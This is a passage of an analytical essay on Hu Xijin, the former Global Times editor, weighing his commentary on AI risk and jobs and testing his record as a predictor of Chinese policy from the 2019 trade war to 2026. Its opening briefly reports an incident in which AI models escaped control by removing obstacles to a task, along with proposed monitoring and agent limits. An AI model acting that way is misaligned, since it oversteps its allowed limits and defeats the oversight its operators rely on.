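Hu differs more clearly from the Qiushi article on why AI escapes control and what to do about it. He wrote of self-awareness and betrayal, while the article said that the models had no malice and were simply removing obstacles to a task, which fits OpenAI's description of the incident better. It also listed remedies, including monitoring, early warning, emergency response, limits on what agents may decide and records of what they do. Hu proposed none of these in September. His November call for governance to keep pace with development is close to the official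 formula of balancing development and security, but he gave priority to jobs.

### Why Hu treats the risk as he does

The conventions of nationalist commentary explain much of how Hu treats catastrophic risk. Within two days he turned a warning about safety into a story about American weakness and hostility. A few hours before his first column on Amodei, the Beijing Daily, a party newspaper, made a similar accusation in *America's "Tech Right" Serves Up a Cold War Script* (2026). An argument that Chinese and American laboratories face the same technical problem would fit badly into this kind of writing.

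Hu probably emphasizes jobs because of his audience. He began his October column by describing people at holiday dinners and in chat groups who expected to lose their jobs. In November he said governance should start with jobs because the issue affected the most people. He may also believe that unemployment is the nearer danger.

Limited knowledge explains Hu's treatment of catastrophic risk better than lack of interest does. He says he is not an AI expert, and his talk of bored, treacherous machines bears this out. There is little sign that he finds the technology boring. In a post on 1 October 2026, explaining how a note from an AI tool had ended up at the bottom of his National Day essay, he said he could no longer do without AI, which finds material for him, checks his facts and takes his dictation.

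Officials' preference for confidence may affect Hu's tone. Wang Weiguang, a senior establishment scholar, has written that humanity "will surely also be capable of controlling" AI (Cowhig's translation, *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*, 2026). Hu ended a 7 November post about jobs similarly, saying that a socialist country should be best able to solve the problem and that everyone should be optimistic.

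Despite this preference, the subject is not forbidden. In an upbeat Global Times article, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) noted that the State Council, China's cabinet, had called for AI risk warnings and emergency response. Chinese scientists speak more bluntly. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there in July 2026 that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed (*The Risk of AI Replacing Humans*, Guancha, 2026). In an earlier dialogue on the Global Times's Chinese website, *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*, he said that the dangers of superintelligence went well beyond jobs, and that the central ones were loss of control and a failure to make its goals match human values.

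## How well Hu's statements have predicted or reflected official policy

Foreign reporters and traders have treated Hu as a bellwether, a source whose statements show where official policy or opinion is heading. A useful bellwether speaks before the government does, turns out to be right, and tells observers something that official sources do not. A commentator who predicts retaliation that a ministry has already promised may reflect policy accurately, but readers could learn as much from the ministry's own statements. Hu's remarks on AI are too few and too recent to show whether he is a useful bellwether on that subject, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects.

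### The trade war of 2019

Hu became known to financial markets during the trade war of Trump's first term. Traders read his tweets to gauge the mood among Chinese negotiators, and the tweets sometimes moved prices, according to FXStreet's *US has the upper hand in US-China trade war* (2019). He often cited authoritative sources without naming them. He told Bloomberg (2019) that tweets he marked "based on what I know" were "definitely true".

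On Friday 23 August 2019, Hu tweeted that Beijing would "soon unveil" retaliatory tariffs on certain American goods (Singh, 2019, *China to soon unveil plan for retaliatory tariffs on some U.S. products*). Xinhua confirmed this later the same day, reporting new tariffs of 5% or 10% on American goods worth $75 billion a year (Caixin Global, 2019, *CX Daily*).

Hu added little to what the government had already said. On the Thursday, a Commerce Ministry spokesman had said that China would have to take countermeasures if the United States imposed its new tariffs. Hu added only that the announcement was close, and gave no rates, products or starting dates. The timing could be very useful to a currency trader, but observers could learn almost nothing about Chinese policy from it.

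On 11 September he tweeted, again "based on what I know", that China would introduce "important measures" to soften the trade war, and that companies from both countries would benefit. He did not specify the measures (Fin24, 2019). China published its first list of American goods exempt from its retaliatory tariffs the same day. These two tweets are the best evidence that someone in government was giving Hu advance notice, or at least that he heard about decisions shortly before the public did.

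Other tweets from that summer are weaker evidence that Hu could predict policy. In early August he wrote that, as far as he knew, China had "recently sped up buying U.S. farm products". The Commerce Ministry had already announced that Chinese firms were beginning to inquire about such purchases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China questions U.S. ‘sincerity’ as Trump threatens new tariffs* (2019). Hu tweeted after the ministry's announcement and claimed more than it had, as he later did on AI. Bloomberg's *China Preparing for Worsening U.S. Ties, Global Times’ Hu Says* quotes him near the end of the month saying that China was "seriously making" preparations for worse relations with Washington, a claim that later events could hardly have disproved.

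Some traders distrusted him. ForexLive's *Global Times Xijin* described him as a supposed sounding board for the government but warned readers that his tweets were "meant to manipulate". ForexLive also suspected that he had made one round of talks sound better than it was. It offered no proof, but the suspicion is reasonable, because an account that was usually accurate would be useful to a government that wanted to influence markets.

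### Threats and advice

In July 2022, seven months after he left the Global Times, Hu commented on a planned visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. He wrote that Chinese fighter jets should obstruct any American fighters escorting her, and that if this failed, "I think it is okay too to shoot down Pelosi's plane." Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August. China held large military exercises around the island but did not interfere with her plane.

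Hu's statement was technically a conditional opinion, not a forecast. But he opened it with "I've conveyed the message", which made it sound as if he were speaking for someone else, and a reader who believed that would have prepared for an act of war.

Hu's advice can also look like prediction when the government later acts in line with it. In May 2020 he urged the government to build more nuclear weapons, including 100 DF-41 intercontinental missiles, and China has since enlarged its arsenal. There is no sign that he knew of a decision to do so or influenced one, and a commentator who calls for many hawkish policies will sometimes see one adopted.

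### Deletions, a reprimand and a long silence

Hu had trouble with the authorities well before he retired. In 2014 he wrote about the excitement in China when the national firewall briefly stopped blocking Google. Censors quickly removed the article, according to William Farris, a former legal director at Google quoted by Global Voices. In 2016 the government reprimanded the Global Times for discussing the use of force to take Taiwan, according to Lin Mao's 2024 chapter on the newspaper and popular nationalism. This is the only one of these episodes in which the authorities' displeasure is on record.

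On 23 February 2023, in his fourth commentary on Vladimir Putin within 24 hours, Hu wrote on Weibo that he sympathized with Russia but that Putin was reckless. He said Putin had treated Ukraine as a chicken he could easily subdue, and called Putin's record in government "rather unsuccessful". Within hours Hu had deleted the critical passages and his readers' comments, according to MEMRI's *On Weibo, Prominent Chinese Journalist Hu Xijin Accuses Putin Of Recklessness* (2023), which translated two Chinese blog articles about the episode.

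Nobody gave an official reason for the deletion. Censors may have ordered it, or Hu may have reconsidered once the post attracted attention. Some officials may have privately agreed with him, which would fit his claim to say what they cannot. But the government never adopted the criticism, so anyone who took the post as a sign that Beijing was turning against Putin would have been misled.

The most serious episode followed the third plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee on economic policy that ended on 18 July 2024. Four days later Hu wrote on WeChat that the resolution had brought "true equality" between the private and state-owned economies and no longer gave either the leading role, which he called a fundamental change. ThePrint's *Hu Xijin, former editor of China’s Global Times, ‘banned’ from social media* (2024), citing Foreign Policy magazine, explained that he based this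 on the omission of the usual statement that public ownership remains the mainstay of the economy.

Foreign analysts read party documents in much the same way, comparing each new text with the last and looking for missing words. Hu had decades of practice and still reached a conclusion that the party did not want anyone to draw. Other commentators quickly contradicted him. One Weibo writer with 7.7 million followers pointed out that the constitution gives public ownership the main role. Hu also wrote that China would pass a law to promote private business by 2029, but he took that from the resolution.

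The post disappeared and Hu fell silent. His last message on X was dated 26 July. ThePrint reported a 30-day ban, but no authority announced one and his Weibo account carried no notice of one. He was still silent in early September, so if there was a ban, either it lasted longer than reported or Hu chose to stay silent after it ended. Many people inferred that the party had punished him, and the timing makes this likely.

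### Japan in November 2025

Hu reversed himself within two weeks during a diplomatic crisis between China and Japan. On 12 November 2025, he called Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi an evil witch who had set off new hatred between the two peoples. On 17 November, he suggested that China could help the Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa, become independent. But on 25 November, he criticized state media for using "harsh language that does not reflect the actual situation" about Takaichi and Japan, and warned against exaggerated information.

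The first two remarks went further than a diplomat could, but they were in line with official anger. The third would have been a poor guide to policy if read as a hint that Beijing wanted to calm things down, because China kept up its pressure on Japan into 2026. Hu may have just decided that the coverage had become silly. That month he also complained that censorship in China was growing.

In the cases examined here, Hu's two clear successes date from 2019, when he edited a party newspaper and the government was making a series of tariff decisions. None of his later statements did as well. With so few cases, this may be chance, but his retirement is an obvious explanation, because a retired editor no longer has regular official business with people who know about decisions and has to rely on friends.

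### Mouthpiece, commercial nationalist or licensed voice

Some evidence suggests that Hu simply repeats what the party wants. Chinese internet users call him "Frisbee Hu", joking that he fetches whatever the government throws. He was also both editor and party secretary of the Global Times. Richard Burger, a former editor at the newspaper, said that after the artist Ai Weiwei's arrest in 2011, Hu ordered Chinese staff to attack Ai in online comments while posing as ordinary readers. This is one former employee's account, but it describes Hu carrying out a campaign rather than offering opinions. However, if Hu only repeated the party's views, there should have been no need to silence him.

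Other writers emphasize the market. Jia Jia, a veteran Chinese journalist quoted by Global Voices, describes the Global Times and Hu as examples of "commercial nationalism", a business model that sells patriotic anger to readers. Chengju Huang, in a 2016 chapter on the newspaper, similarly calls it "conservative popular journalism". Hu's remark that the paper served both the government and the market fits this view, as does his reported income. In 2020 Apple Daily, a Hong Kong newspaper hostile to Beijing, put his salary at 570,000 yuan a year and his earnings from online platforms at 12 million. Even if the figure for online earnings was much too high, he had a strong financial reason to attract attention.

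This reading explains Hu's exaggeration better than any theory that he follows secret instructions. It also raises the question of who influences whom. In *Popular nationalism*, Zeng and Sparks discuss a scholarly dispute over whether the party has to make concessions to popular feeling. They distinguish official nationalism, which stresses the unity of the Chinese people, from a popular kind that favours the Han ethnic majority. Hu's claim that ethnicity was behind Jensen Huang's short-lived resignation appeals to shared descent, so it is closer to the popular kind.

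A third group of writers thinks the authorities allow Hu to say more than officials can and pull him back when he goes too far. The evidence is that his career has included both freedom and punishment. Lingua Sinica notes that the Global Times sometimes seems to have more latitude than other party media to act as an attack dog. The Economist called the newspaper's role "peculiar" in a 2018 headline, and Han Zhang's 2021 profile in the Guardian presented Hu as both China's "troll king" and the voice of its nationalism.

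The Diplomat's 2022 article *Is China Putting 'Wolf Warriors' on a Leash?* connected Hu's departure from the Global Times with an effort to tone down confrontational diplomacy, after Xi told the Politburo in May 2021 that China should communicate better with the world. Hu has not always argued for the hardest line. In a 2013 book he called liberals a necessary counterweight to conservatives, and he wanted the media to be pragmatic rather than left or right.

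The licensed-voice reading explains the most evidence and is compatible with the commercial one. The authorities tolerate Hu's exaggeration, and he has a commercial incentive to exaggerate. But their tolerance doesn't mean they brief him on policy. If this reading is correct, his published posts show mainly what officials are willing to tolerate, and an enforced deletion is better evidence of their views than most of what he leaves online. Even that evidence arrives late, and outsiders can rarely tell whether Hu or a censor removed a post. Jia also thinks the space for this kind of commentary is shrinking, which would make Hu more cautious and his posts even less informative.

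### Whether any of this carries over to AI

None of Hu's AI remarks described in earlier sections revealed a Chinese decision on AI or chips before the government announced it. The closest known case is a warning about travel.

On 23 July 2026 Hu advised Yang Zhilin and Liang Wenfeng, the founders of Moonshot and DeepSeek, to stay away from the United States for the time being. He said their core colleagues should do the same, and that they should all also avoid the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. A week earlier Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had accused the company of large-scale theft through distillation, and Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions.

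Hu feared that Washington would arrest the founders on invented charges of stealing intellectual property or threatening national security. He cited Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canada detained in 2018. He presented this as a personal reminder and admitted that the arrests might never happen.

The Chinese government reportedly began restricting travel by AI researchers before the post appeared, so the post did not predict the policy. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were discouraging leading AI executives from visiting the United States and its allies unless the trip was essential. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Liang had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February.

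The officials' reported motives included the fear that Hu later expressed. They worried that the United States might detain Chinese experts and use them as leverage in negotiations, according to *China warns AI executives over US travel*, GZERO Media's summary of the Journal's report. They also feared that travellers would give away technical information, a concern that Hu did not mention in his reported remarks. By May 2026, some of the industry's most prominent figures reportedly needed government approval to go abroad (Park, 2026, *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself*).

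Hu's post came about 16 months after the first report, and foreign readers could have learned more from the newspapers. It does reflect a real official concern, which it stated bluntly to a large Chinese audience.

Hu added little on the distillation charges either, dismissing them as American hysteria over how fast Chinese models were catching up. The Commerce Ministry also rejected the charges, but argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry's answer is more revealing because it defends the practice while denying that Chinese companies had used it on American models.

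AI is also harder for an informal source to cover than tariffs were. In 2019 traders knew China would respond and wanted to know when. On chips, outsiders want to know why Beijing restricts imports that its own companies need, and how long the restrictions will last. A well-connected friend might tell Hu that an announcement was coming, but he would need much better access to learn the reasons behind it.

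Niutanqin, the blog that took a mild view of the H20 approval in 2025, may have better access than Hu, who no longer holds a senior job in state media. The blog's author is Liu Hong, deputy editor-in-chief of Xinhua's website, according to ChinaTechNews' *How Beijing's Top Propaganda Proxy Turned Jensen Huang's Brutal Senate Grilling* (2026). After Huang testified to the US Senate on 3 December 2026, Liu published an essay called "The Disciplining of Jensen Huang Has Begun", which spread widely on Chinese social media. He described the hearing as a trial with a prewritten script and argued that Huang was under suspicion because of the face he was born with. He also repeated Huang's warning that cutting ties with China would hand 40% to 60% of the world market to Chinese competitors.

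ChinaTechNews considers Liu a semi-official channel because he often cites unnamed officials before formal announcements and because Foreign Ministry spokespeople have cited his articles. That would be a stronger record than Hu's, but the article gives no examples. Liu's essay on Huang announced no policy and, published on WeChat under a pen name, lacks the authority of a marked Xinhua commentary. Hu had made the argument about Huang's ethnicity three weeks before Liu, a serving state-media editor, but both men were writing about American politics and neither disclosed anything about China's plans for chips.
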